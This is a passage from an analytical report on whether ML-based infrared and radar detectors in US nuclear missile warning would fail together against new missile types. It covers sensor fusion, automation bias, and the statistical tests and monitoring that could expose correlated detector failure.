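Other missiles affect detection in different ways. The altitudes in the next table are illustrative, except for the glider's. The times assume that the radar is beside the target and can search down to the horizon.

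| Missile | What infrared satellites would detect | What radar would detect | Likely verdict of detectors trained on ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glide vehicle at 40 km | The launch, then a faint glow | The glider, for about 3 minutes | An attack or a test with the wrong impact point; radar reports nothing until near the end |
| Fractional orbital weapon at 150 km | The launch, and perhaps a short braking burn | An object in orbit, for about 3 minutes, if the radar faces the right way | A space launch, then a satellite |
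| Ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, at 300 km | The launch, with an early turn | The warhead, for about 5 minutes | An attack, confirmed late |
| Cruise missile at 100 m | Little or nothing | Nothing until it is about 36 km away | Nothing to judge |

A fractional orbital weapon goes into a low orbit and brakes out of it before completing a full circuit, so it can approach from any direction. Guillot says Vladimir Putin has announced this ability for the Sarmat, a heavy missile that Russia is still testing. It would let the missile approach from the south, where Russia hopes to evade the older American radars. In a 2026 statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Davis says China's DF-5C, unveiled in September 2025, may have the same ability.

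Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026) that China had flown a missile that could drop nuclear warheads from orbit "with virtually no warning". That seems too strong, because infrared satellites should detect the launch as easily as any other. A missile taking a southern route from Russia would also travel about 30,000 kilometres and fly for over an hour, twice as long as an ordinary missile.

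The extra time is useful only if somebody suspects an attack. A rocket that puts a weapon into orbit looks very much like a space launch, and a detector trained on past launches would probably classify it as one. A radar that later picked up the weapon would detect one more object in orbit. General Stephen Whiting, the head of Space Command, told the same hearing that the number of trackable objects had just passed 50,000. Both detectors could measure correctly and still miss the attack. Retraining might help if the software learned to use other clues, such as a launch from a missile silo, an unannounced flight or an unusual heading, but a few satellites have also been launched from silos.

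A depressed trajectory is a flatter, faster path for an ordinary ballistic missile. Tracy and Wright calculate that a missile with a 500-kilogram warhead would take about 21 minutes to fly 8,500 kilometres on such a path. The infrared detector should recognise the rocket, and the warhead still flies ballistically, so engineers can simulate this case well and retrain for it before anyone has flown it. Distinguishing the missile from a glider is harder. In the model, both use the same rocket and make similar turns during the burn, so an infrared detector with only boost-phase data might not be able to tell them apart.

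Cruise missiles fly low through the atmosphere on air-breathing engines. They have no large rocket plume, and the Earth's curve hides them from ground radars until they are very close. An attack by cruise missiles alone could therefore pass both strategic warning sensors without either detector making an error, and retraining the detectors would not help. The United States relies on other systems, such as radar aircraft, to find them. Guillot says that in 2025 Russia sent submarines carrying such missiles on long deployments in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

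### When both detectors learn from the same mistake

Engineers need examples of a new missile before it is used in an attack. They may have recordings of a few foreign tests, but otherwise they must simulate what each sensor would detect, using intelligence estimates of the missile's size, shape, speed and engine. No public document describes how this would work for American learned detectors, but it would be natural for the infrared and radar teams to use the same estimates. An error in one of those estimates would then mislead both detectors about the same missile.

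The dispute over the HTV-2 illustrates how this could happen. Tracy and Wright assumed a ballistic coefficient (a measure of how easily an object passes through air) of 13,000 kilograms per square metre, while Candler and Leyva calculated 4,680. At 6 kilometres per second, a glider with the lower coefficient would fly at an altitude of about 57 kilometres instead of 50 and, according to Tracy and Wright's reply, would be roughly half as bright in the infrared. Radar could first detect it at a distance of about 855 kilometres instead of 800.

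The radar error is small in that case. A mistake about lift and drag would affect radar more. If engineers assumed a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6 and the real missile achieved 3.5 (an invented figure), the missile would end a 5,000-kilometre glide at about 4.8 kilometres per second instead of 4.1. A radar detector that used speed to recognise gliders might then reject it, and the infrared detector would have been trained on the wrong brightness. Tracy and Wright note that the HTV-2's ratio was relatively low, so a better glider is quite plausible.

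Simulations can differ even when they use the same vehicle shape. Tracy and Wright compare Candler and Leyva's results with an earlier simulation of the same vehicle by Niu and colleagues. At similar speeds and angles, Niu's glider emits about 100 kilowatts per steradian in the SBIRS-like band, while Candler and Leyva's emits about 18. Niu's glider flies a few kilometres lower, in denser air, but Tracy and Wright say this doesn't appear to explain the whole difference, and nobody has established which simulation is closer to reality. A detector trained on the brighter version might discard the dimmer one as noise.

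In terms of Littlewood and Miller's model, shared estimates make the same missiles hard for both detectors, even though their sensors rely on different physics. Retraining would correct this if it added real flight data or better estimates, but not if it reused the same mistaken simulation.

Real data on a new missile may arrive late. North Korea unveiled the Hwasong-20, a new solid-fuelled intercontinental missile, in October 2025, and Guillot said in March 2026 that it had yet to be proven in a flight test. Until it flew, nobody could record its plume or radar track. Collins, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, told a House committee that the United States must assume all threatening missiles can manoeuvre in every phase of flight, and should expect "diverse unanticipated missile threats". However often the Space Force retrains a detector, it cannot include examples of a missile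 that nobody anticipated.

### Which failures could retraining cure?

The ways in which a new missile could defeat the pair of sensors fall into four groups.

| Outcome | Example | Could retraining cure it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one sensor can detect the missile | A glider in mid-flight, below the radar horizon | It could help the infrared detector, but not the radar | Forward or over-the-horizon radars |
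| Both can detect it, but the second confirms too late | A glider or depressed-trajectory warhead near its target | No | Radars that detect it earlier |
| Both misread it because they learned from the same estimates | A glider that is dimmer and faster than the simulations | Yes, with real data or better estimates | More observation of foreign tests |
| Radar searches where infrared software predicted a ballistic path | A glider far below the predicted arc | Yes, by correcting the prediction | A radar search that does not depend on the prediction |

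The top two rows weaken the argument for slower retraining the most. The radar can't detect a glider for most of its flight, so it can't correct the infrared detector's mistakes during that time. Any delay in updating the infrared detector therefore has its full effect on the first alert, and even a prompt update wouldn't produce a timely second confirmation.

The fixes for the other two problems depend on frequent, or at least well-timed, updates. If a foreign test showed the estimates were wrong, both detectors would need the new data. Leaving one unchanged because the other existed would defeat the purpose of having two.

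### A new rocket that is not a nuclear attack

A new space rocket could also cause a false alarm, especially if a country launched it from an unfamiliar site without notice. Whiting told senators that space launchers use technology not very different from that of intercontinental missiles. An old infrared detector might classify the rocket's plume as a missile's, and a radar detector might make the same mistake while the rocket was still climbing. The both-sensors rule can't block a joint false alarm like this. Further tracking would usually correct it, because once the rocket reached orbital speed, its predicted path would no longer end on the ground. Retraining the detectors on the new rocket would also help, but advance notice of the launch would be quicker and cheaper.

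A conventionally armed missile is a harder case. Guillot says China has begun to field an intercontinental missile that can reach Alaska and carries a glide vehicle with a conventional warhead. If China fired it, the detectors would be right to report an attack, but a learned label of "nuclear" would be wrong. Infrared satellites detect the rocket and the hot glider, and radars detect the body, but neither can detect which type of warhead is inside.

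If China put nuclear warheads on similar gliders, neither more training examples of the missile nor more infrared satellites or radars would show whether an incoming missile was nuclear. Staff would have to rely on intelligence about where China bases each version, on how many missiles were coming and on what they seemed to be aimed at. Agreement between the sensors might make matters worse if officers thought it confirmed the type of warhead as well as the launch.

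### New satellites and radars

American commanders now say that countering these weapons starts with better sensors. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told the March hearing that sensors able to detect and track advanced hypersonic, cruise and orbital weapons are "step one" of Golden Dome, the planned national missile defence. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he also links such weapons to a need for integrated warning and more data-sharing. Asked how urgent the new sensors were, Whiting replied that the threats "are present today".

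He described three planned groups of satellites: one to track missiles from low Earth orbit, one to track them from medium Earth orbit, and a modernised strategic group in geosynchronous orbit. Together they should track a missile from launch to impact, whereas the present system is best at detecting launches. Some of the hardware has already been tested. The Congressional Research Service reports that in March 2025 the Missile Defense Agency and the Navy used data from the Hypersonic and Ballistic Tracking Space Sensor to detect and track a manoeuvring hypersonic target and simulate an interception.

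Interception is a separate problem from warning and is further behind. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), Assistant Secretary Marc Berkowitz said the United States had no defence against hypersonic weapons or advanced cruise missiles. General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, aims to deliver an operational capability by summer 2028.

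The tracking satellites would greatly improve infrared coverage by keeping a glider in view near the end of its flight, when SBIRS might lose it. But they would still provide only one phenomenology, however many of them detected the glider, and a rule that required radar detection could not be met until the glider rose above the radar's horizon.

Senator Dan Sullivan said at the March hearing that the new long-range discrimination radar in Alaska was running. It may well be better at telling warheads from other objects, but greater sensitivity does not let it detect objects hidden by the curve of the Earth. Over-the-horizon radar looks more promising for an earlier second confirmation of a glider, provided it works reliably enough for nuclear warning.

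Detectors also need retraining for new sensors. A satellite in low orbit crosses the scene quickly and views it from changing angles, so an infrared detector trained on SBIRS data could be out of date as soon as the Space Force connects it to the new satellites.

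## Does combining the sensor data in one AI model remove the second check?

In the examples so far, the infrared and radar detectors each produced a verdict, and a rule or an officer compared the two. Engineers could instead train one model on both sensors' data to produce a single "fused verdict". The system might then have dual phenomenology in name only, because both sensors would contribute to the verdict but staff might be unable to tell whether each had detected a missile.

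### Three ways to combine two sensors

A system can combine the data early, midway or late in its processing. *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (De Zan, Tavaris and colleagues, 2026) explains these options for finding drones with colour and infrared cameras, and much the same options exist in missile warning.

To pool raw data, engineers align the two images pixel by pixel, stack them into one and train a single detector on the result. De Zan and colleagues replaced the blue part of each colour image with the infrared image. The detector produces one result, so operators have no separate infrared result to check. In missile warning, this method would suit several infrared satellites better than a satellite and a radar, whose data look nothing alike and arrive minutes apart.

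**Pooling features.** Separate software for each sensor first computes features, such as how a plume's brightness changes or how fast a radar track moves. A joint model then combines them into one verdict. An operator could inspect the features but could not easily find out how much each one affected the verdict. The learned weights that determine how much a self-driving car's model relies on each sensor are "neither characterized nor auditable", according to *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*.

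Each sensor can have its own detector, with a rule or a person combining the detectors' finished judgements. Dual phenomenology assumes this arrangement.

| Method | Can an operator tell which sensor detected the missile? | What happens if one input is stale? | What needs retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling raw data | Only roughly, by rerunning the model without one input | The verdict may be wrong in either direction, and no disagreement reveals it | The whole model |
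| Pooling features | Only if designers add a separate output for each sensor | The joint model may go on trusting the stale features | That sensor's software, and usually the joint model |
| Comparing judgements | Yes | The verdicts may disagree, which gives staff a reason to investigate | Only the stale detector |

The last column matters for the argument for slower retraining. If a new satellite changed the infrared data, engineers would have to retrain a pooled model and then retest how it handles radar. Pooling would therefore make each update more work, which gives engineers a reason to postpone it, but would also remove the separate radar check that was supposed to make postponing safe.

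### What fusion gains

A fused model may find a dim target sooner, because signals too weak for either detector to report alone can add up to a detection. Random noise in one sensor also tends to cancel against noise in the other, and a well-designed system can keep working if one sensor fails.

In the earlier example, two stale detectors under the both-sensors rule raised a false alarm on one harmless launch in 10,000 and missed 51 percent of attacks. Suppose a fused system instead adds the two scores and compares the total with a single threshold. If the scores vary independently and follow the same bell curves as before, the average totals for attacks and harmless launches are about 4.0 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.9 for one detector. At the same false-alarm rate, the fused system misses 38 percent of attacks.

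The combined model does better because a strong signal from one sensor can make up for a weak one from the other. But this also removes the second check. In this example, an infrared score 5.3 standard deviations above the harmless average would trigger an alarm even if the radar score were average for a harmless launch. Ordinary noise almost never produces such a score, but a fault or an unfamiliar kind of glare might. Under the both-sensors rule, the radar detector would block the alarm.

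Combining sensor data has also improved classification in field experiments. In *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps of Image*, Sakellariou, Votis and colleagues (2024) trained models to distinguish drones from birds and other false alarms at distances of up to 1.3 kilometres. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of drones found with the share of alarms that were correct. A model that used only a thermal camera scored 0.91. Adding features from an optical camera raised the score to 0.93, and then adding radar raised it to 0.95. Together, these additions almost halved the gap to a perfect score of 1. The gain may be smaller in a live system, which would not have the correct labels that the researchers used to match radar samples with camera data.

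Pooling sensor data in one model doesn't always work better than combining the results of separate detectors. De Zan and colleagues' model, which pooled the raw data, found 83 percent of drones, compared with 77 percent when they merged two detectors' results, but they had only 100 test images. In *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), a wildlife study, comparing the detectors' results worked better than pooling for the main target, occupied nests. The visible and thermal detectors made largely unrelated false detections, and software that compared their results identified 90 percent of those false detections.

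Drone sensors usually observe the same object within about a second of each other. But a model that combined SBIRS and ground radar data would have no radar data for roughly the first ten minutes of an intercontinental missile's flight, so its early "fused" results would rely on infrared alone. The model might help later, when staff need to match the object on the radar with the one the satellite lost. For a faint glider, the greatest benefit would probably come from pooling data from several infrared satellites, which could improve detection while keeping the radar check separate.

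### When a model with two inputs relies on one

A joint model might receive both infrared and radar data but learn to use only one. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) summarises research which found that models with several kinds of input often use only some of them, because training tends to favour the input the model learns from fastest. Once the model gets most examples right from that input, it gains little by learning from the others.

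In *Strong Fused Performance Can Mask Branch Collapse in a Dual-View Heart-Sound Classifier*, Khan, Islam and Iqbal (2026) report an extreme case in which a model relied almost entirely on one of its two inputs. The model received each heart recording as both a waveform and a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. It scored 0.94 at separating normal from abnormal recordings, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Blanking out the spectrogram changed the score by 0.00005, while blanking out the waveform lowered it to 0.49.

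The spectrogram branch contained 72 percent of the model's adjustable numbers, and the same design scored 0.93 when Khan and colleagues trained it on spectrograms alone. The spectrograms therefore contained useful information, but joint training had not taught the model to use it. Khan and colleagues could not have discovered this from the joint model's excellent overall score.

They confirmed this kind of collapse on only one of three datasets, and both inputs came from the same recording, so the experiment shows only that collapse can happen. In another test, they planted an artificial clue to the right answer in one input or the other, and the model came to rely on whichever input contained it. The bright infrared plume of past missile launches is a strong clue of this kind, so a joint missile model might learn to depend on it and learn little from radar.

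In the invented crisis, an alarm from one stale detector meant a 7 percent chance of attack, while agreement between two up-to-date ones meant 99.9 percent. If a fused model relied entirely on stale infrared data, its alarm would mean only a 7 percent chance. Staff who thought the alarm reflected two up-to-date sensors might treat an attack as almost certain.

A model that combines sensors can lose its advantage when conditions change. Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, trained models to tell whether cows were lying or standing, using motion sensors in collars, sensors in the cows' stomachs and a weather station. On cows excluded from training but recorded in the same year, the model with all the sensors scored 0.89 and a collar-only model scored 0.83. On new cows a year later, the model with all the sensors fell to 0.49 and the collar-only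 model to 0.54.

The model with all the sensors still relied most heavily on activity readings from the stomach sensors, although its predictions had become much worse. Adding those sensors to the collar data cut the score for recognising cows that were lying down from 0.52 to 0.14. The advantage of having more sensors had clearly gone, but the gap between 0.49 and 0.54 means little by itself, because the second year's data came from one herd on three August days and results varied widely between cows.

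Training can reduce this dependence. In *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026) used a camera, lidar and satellite positioning to predict which radio beam would best reach a moving car. Pooling raw camera and lidar data gave the right answer 46 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the camera alone. They then built a model that pooled features instead, and randomly removed or degraded its inputs during training. This training raised accuracy by 32 percentage points when the lidar was missing and the camera was blurred. It also helped when the position readings froze.

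Hosseini and colleagues caution that the model is reliable only in conditions that its training represents well. Random removal teaches a model to work without radar, but may not teach it to recognise a new missile whose radar data look normal but mean something different. They also gave each sensor's branch its own output during training, but used only the joint output for the final prediction. A missile warning system could keep and display such outputs, though they would be less independent than those of separate detectors, because joint training affects every branch.

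Khan and colleagues found that their model used both inputs if they trained its branches separately before joining them. The joined model did not clearly outperform a simple average of the two separate models' scores, so in that case keeping the judgements separate would have reduced performance little or not at all.

### What Chinese research suggests about China's warning system

In an April 2026 study for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom argue that combining sensor data into a single verdict may already be weakening dual phenomenology in China. China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could require the two to agree, but the researchers think it probably doesn't.

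Much of Richter and Tom's evidence comes from technical papers. Researchers linked to the Chinese military, some of them at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have proposed combining data from several sensors to recognise ballistic missiles faster. Some of these systems use machine learning to produce a single fused output. Richter and Tom warn that such outputs can make it harder to trace a detection to a particular type of sensor. Officers under time pressure might also accept a high-confidence fused result instead of waiting for two separate ones.

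They also see signs that China values speed over caution. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed detections, unlike American military analysts. More recently, the head of an office at a missile force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. A 2020 military textbook stresses rapid response and barely mentions false alarms.

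Some of the evidence points the other way. A writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation, and Xi Jinping has affirmed that humans should stay involved in decisions on nuclear use. Richter and Tom acknowledge that research on fusion doesn't prove the absence of a dual phenomenology requirement, and that secrecy makes China's actual practice hard to assess with high confidence. They list three signs that would suggest it has one:

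- fused outputs only advise officers and do not form the basis for nuclear use;
- separate algorithms or assessments exist for each type of sensor;
- Chinese leaders talk more about the risk of false alarms.

They found few of these signs in Chinese journals and discussions.

Published papers are weak evidence about secret launch procedures, because researchers can study sensor fusion, a standard engineering problem, without any change in how officers confirm an attack. A Chinese analyst who read the Defense Innovation Unit's request for a tool that combines radar, satellite and other data could conclude, on similarly weak evidence, that the United States was abandoning dual phenomenology.

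The concern about missed detections seems to be better evidence. Requiring both sensors to agree makes a missed attack more likely, and China has long feared that a first strike could destroy its relatively small nuclear force. Such a government might reasonably accept more false alarms to reduce the risk of missing an attack. If so, combining the sensor data into one verdict would be a result of China's priorities more than a cause of them.

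### Do two infrared satellites count as a second check?

In stereo coverage, two satellites view the same launch from different angles. This locates the missile more accurately and exposes a fault in either satellite, because the working one would not report the same false launch.

Geoffrey Forden, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008) that preventing false alarms may be an even more important reason for stereo coverage. Sunlight reflects most strongly off clouds when the sun, the clouds and the satellite nearly line up, so a satellite elsewhere would usually not detect the glint. Forden noted that Russia guarded against glints like those of 1983 by keeping satellites in two kinds of orbit, which viewed the American missile fields from very different directions.

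Stereo coverage is therefore a good check on glare. It can also help with fires, since two views can establish that a heat source is staying on the ground. It helps much less with a harmless rocket, because the plume is real and both satellites would detect it. Suppose half of an outdated infrared detector's false alarms came from glare and half from unfamiliar space rockets. A second satellite might halve the false alarms by removing those from glare, but adding a third satellite would remove almost none of those from rockets.

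The same limit applies to missed attacks. A second satellite may have a better view of a faint missile, but if both satellites send their data to a detector that treats dim plumes as clutter, the detector could discard the missile's signal from both.

The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed treats stereo coverage as a way to improve infrared warning. For regional warning, it rates satellite coverage of an area green only if two satellites view all of it. For strategic warning, it rates infrared and radar separately, so a second satellite can't replace a radar.

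The two American satellites in a stereo pair may also have become more alike. For years, one could be an SBIRS satellite and the other an older DSP satellite with a different sensor. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported on 1 October that the Space Force had retired the last two DSP satellites. Until it adds new types, the satellites in a pair are more likely to share a design and any weakness in it.

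### Shared software on the ground

Different satellites can still depend on the same processing. In the 2011 instruction, one control station combined data from both satellite generations into event reports, and a second site ran in parallel as a backup. The backup protects against a fire or power cut, but if both sites run the same outdated detector, they will make the same mistake.

The planned system continues this arrangement. Shephard Media's *Raytheon missile warning data processing system declared operational* reports that the FORGE processing software can handle data from SBIRS and its future replacement, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared. In May 2025 the Space Force awarded SciTec $259 million to build on that software, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing Ahead With Missile Warning Ground System* (2025).

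On a shared platform, engineers could correct a stale detector once and send the update to every satellite's data stream, but a bad update could spread just as quickly. Space Systems Command says that FORGE's open design makes it easier for more vendors to take part, so the platform could in principle run several competing detectors.

If ground radar data is added to FORGE as planned, infrared and radar could still have separate detectors, but a fault in the part of the platform they share might corrupt both detectors' results or the messages that report them. Staff exposed the processing faults of 1979 and 1980 by checking sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. To do the same with FORGE, they would need a route from each sensor to the warning centre that bypasses FORGE.

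### When operators see the machine's verdict first

People can still undo the separation between detectors. In *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, Falcone (2019) lists the individual user, data and algorithms as main sources of vulnerability in machine-learning systems for nuclear command.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking it against other information. Drawing on psychological research, Johnson argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that keeping a person in the loop doesn't remove this bias. People who share a task with a machine may put in less effort, much as they do in a group, and may overlook or dismiss information that contradicts the machine's output. Johnson cites a US Army investigation that found automation bias was a factor when Patriot missile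 crews fired on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

If a screen in the warning centre shows "missile, 97 percent" before the radar crew has reported, the crew might accept a doubtful echo as confirmation. If it shows "harmless", they might dismiss the echo of a real missile. In either case, the crew's report would partly repeat the machine's output, so an outdated infrared detector could affect the radar report even if the radar worked correctly.

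An officer could also count the same evidence twice. The fused verdict includes the infrared data, and early in the flight it may be based on that data alone. If the fused verdict and an infrared report both indicate an attack, the officer may mistake them for two independent confirmations.

Training can help, as Johnson notes that people who had learned about automation bias were less likely to make some kinds of error. Warning centres could also require the infrared and radar crews to record their own assessments before seeing the fused model's result. That might take only seconds, but the time between radar detection and the president's order is short. It could also delay the response to a faint missile that only the fused model had detected.

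A reasonable compromise would be to use fused verdicts for the first alert and for directing sensors, and to require separate assessments before anyone reports high confidence. The radar crew would still know that an alert had gone out, so their assessment would not be fully independent. But officers could at least see whether the radar had detected a missile.

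## Can anyone show in advance that the two detectors would not fail together?

Even if the infrared and radar detectors stay separate, a planner who relies on one to back up the other needs to know how often both would fail on the same event. Nobody has launched a nuclear attack on the United States, so there is no direct experience of this. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, contrasted missile detection with intelligence forecasts of war. Analysts can check their forecasts against many lesser crises, but a missile detection system can undergo only limited tests. Other countries' missile launches provide some of those tests.

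### Launches are plentiful, but new missile types are not

Fifty launches of the same missile provide good evidence about how the detectors handle that missile, but very little about how they would handle its successor. Each missile type therefore counts as roughly one trial for predicting performance on new types, however often it has flown.

Suppose the detectors never fail together in n independent trials. If the true rate of joint failure were p, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

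p = 3 ÷ n.

If the two detectors are tested on n new missile types and never fail together, the statistical rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate of joint failure is no higher than 3 ÷ n. Thirty types without a joint failure would therefore support a limit of only about 10 percent, and a limit of 1 percent would take 300 types.

Thirty types may also count as fewer than 30 independent trials. If they are ten families of three near-identical missiles, they count as about ten, and the limit rises to 26 percent. (The rule of three gives 30 percent, which is slightly too high for a sample this small.) The calculation also treats future missiles as random draws from the same population as past ones, but an adversary may design a missile to avoid detection.

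Everyday launches are more informative about false alarms. In the earlier example, two stale detectors with correlated failures jointly raised five false alarms a year. The chance of a year without any would be less than 1 percent, so a correlation that strong would soon become obvious. But confirming a rate as low as the one in 10,000 that independence predicts would take 30,000 harmless launches without a joint false alarm. At 1,000 launches a year, that would take 30 years, during which both the rockets and the detectors would change.

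### Hiding a missile from both detectors

Engineers can learn more from the missiles they already know by treating them as unknown. The best available test would work roughly as follows.

1. Choose a missile type for which there are both infrared and radar data, and remove every example of it from both training sets, including simulated examples and close variants.
2. Retrain both detectors on the remaining data, with the same procedures and thresholds as in service.
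3. Present the hidden missile to each detector, in varied weather and from varied angles, and record whether each recognises it.
4. Put that type back, hide the next one, and repeat until every type has had a turn.
5. Count the types that both detectors missed. Compare this with the number expected if they failed independently, which is the infrared miss rate times the radar miss rate times the number of types.

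Engineers could run the same test on space rockets to count how often both detectors raise a false alarm together. The next table shows an invented result for 30 missile types.

| | Radar detector recognises the type | Radar detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Infrared detector recognises the type** | 17 | 4 |
| **Infrared detector misses it** | 4 | 5 |

Each detector misses nine types, or 30 percent, so if they failed independently, the expected number of joint misses would be 2.7. The test found five. Under the either-sensor rule, the system would therefore miss 17 percent of new types instead of the predicted 9 percent. Under the both-sensors rule, it would miss 43 percent instead of 51. But detectors that fail independently would still produce five or more joint misses about 6 percent of the time, so the result could reasonably be read as either bad luck or a warning that the detectors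 tend to fail together.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, used the same four outcomes to assess an industrial shutdown system with two channels. In one of their examples, the channels face 10,000 emergencies, one fails ten times, the other fails five times, and they never fail together. They interpreted this as a sign of negative correlation, saying that independent channels would have failed together 2.5 times. That figure looks like a mistake, because the expected number is 10 × 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.005. Independent channels would almost certainly have had no joint failures either, and channels with a moderate positive correlation might also have had none. When joint failures are this rare, even a long test provides little evidence about independence.

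The hidden-missile test also has gaps that more types would not fill:

- **Missiles unlike any known one.** If engineers hide one glide vehicle but leave the others in the training data, the detectors still get some preparation for it. Hiding all the gliders at once is a more realistic test of surprise, but it reduces the number of trials to the number of families.
- **Mistakes in the simulations.** If engineers have to simulate a missile, the same wrong estimate of its size or speed may be in both the training data and the test. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) notes a "substantial domain discrepancy" between simulated and measured radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, which are much easier to measure than a foreign missile. Training on simulations and testing on real recordings would expose some of these mistakes.
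- **Cueing.** The test gives the radar detector a clean recording of the missile. In a real attack the radar might never collect that data, because infrared software had predicted the wrong path.
- **Repeated use.** Each time engineers adjust the detectors in response to the results, they fit them a little more closely to the same 30 types, and those types become less useful as stand-ins for new ones.

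A variant that splits the data by date would be more relevant to the retraining interval. Engineers could train both detectors on everything recorded up to, say, 2016, then test them on missiles that appeared in each later year. This would show how quickly the detectors became outdated and whether they did so together. The results would be rough because each year would have only a few new missile types.

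### What disagreement between the sensors can reveal

Once the detectors are in service, staff can compare their verdicts on every launch that both sensors observe, whether it is a missile test, a space launch or part of a war. Turner described how a central computer could match the reports by time and path, allowing for the radar seeing the launch later, and sort the events into four groups. An event is "verified" if the reports match and "partially verified" if they match only in some respects. It is "unverified" if one system reported it and the other should have but didn't, and "unverifiable" if it was outside the area that both systems cover.

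The unverified events are the ones that help staff find a stale detector. Suppose both sensors observe 20 foreign missile tests a year. At the error rates given earlier, two fresh detectors would disagree on fewer than one test a year on average. If one detector went stale, they would disagree on about six, and staff would probably notice within the year. Staff could then use later tracking or the launching country's announcement to find out which detector was right.

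The American strategic radars could not verify many launches, though, because wartime launches are mostly of short-range missiles, which stay low and fly far from those radars. Such launches can provide valuable new data for an infrared detector, but the radar detector would have no data to confirm or contradict its results. Regional radars might observe these launches, but their detectors would be different from the ones that need checking.

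Agreement is much harder to interpret, because two detectors that make the same mistake still agree. The stale pair with correlated failures disagreed on only 2 percent of attacks, while two fresh detectors with independent errors disagree on 4 percent. A monitor that counted disagreements would therefore score the stale pair higher.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discusses this weakness in a common monitoring method that compares two detectors trained on the same data. The researchers instead tried to estimate a single detector's error rate without knowing the right answers. They used 71 recordings of ships, buoys and waves that a coastal radar in China made over three days. They trained a detector on one recording, tested it on the other 70, and repeated this with seven other training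 recordings.

When the task was to tell targets from sea clutter, estimates of the detector's accuracy based on its own confidence were wrong by 32 percentage points on average, because the detector remained confident after the sea had changed and its answers had become unreliable. The best new method was wrong by only 2 points. It compares the mix of answers the detector now gives with the mix of correct labels in its training data. If a tenth of the training examples were targets and the detector now reports targets three tenths of the time, at least a fifth of its answers must be wrong, provided that the true share of targets is still a tenth.

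This method could work well for a missile detector that starts to mistake glints from a new satellite for missiles, since the flood of false detections would stand out. It is less suited to revealing missed attacks. It assumes that no new kind of target appears and that the proportions of existing kinds stay about the same, but a new missile type would violate the first assumption, and countries test more missiles in some years than in others. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled data alone generally can't determine a detector's true performance.

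Staff already record some of the information that monitoring would need. According to Hayes, the 2011 Strategic Command instruction requires regional warning units to explain in their daily reports what caused any known typing errors. Keeping a similar log for strategic warning, with both detectors' scores for every event, would take little effort, but it would still include only the errors that somebody had noticed.

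### Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs

A detector might instead flag an event as unlike its training data, or leave it unclassified. This would be especially valuable for a new missile, because the flag doesn't depend on the other sensor giving a different result.

One approach leaves missiles out of the training data. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, trained a radar detector only on background echoes and had it flag anything that did not fit. At the same false-alarm rate, it found more weak targets than standard detectors in simulations and in real recordings of the sea. Such a detector can't have outdated training data about missiles, because it has none. It can still become outdated when the background changes, which would cause false alarms. It also can't tell an attack from a space launch, so it could replace a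 detector trained on missiles for detection but not for discrimination.

Other detectors learn known types and try to reject unknown ones. Researchers often score them by the chance that a randomly chosen unknown input gets a lower familiarity score than a randomly chosen known one, so 50 percent is guessing. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested such a detector on radar profiles of targets under jamming. It identified 96 percent of known targets correctly and scored 90.5 percent on this measure. At that score, if the familiarity scores of known and unknown targets follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags one known target in 100 would catch only about a third of the unknown ones.

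Scores are higher when the problem is in the sensor. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) reports scores of 97 to 99 percent for flagging noisy car radar data with some receiver channels missing. A new missile is a different problem because it could produce clean data.

The hardest inputs to flag are those that closely resemble something familiar. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that image classifiers, including aircraft classifiers, often accepted such inputs with high confidence, and that more capable underlying models could make this worse. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence for the particular class the classifier has chosen, and it substantially reduced these errors. A glide vehicle on a familiar booster is this kind of input, and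 the infrared detector might have no basis for flagging it during the boost phase.

The flag can also become outdated. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), a paper on identifying radio transmitters, warns that thresholds for rejecting unknown devices may become unreliable on a new receiver. If the same is true of a new satellite, engineers would have to recalibrate the flag just when they needed it to judge whether the detector was outdated.

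### Would the flag help an operator?

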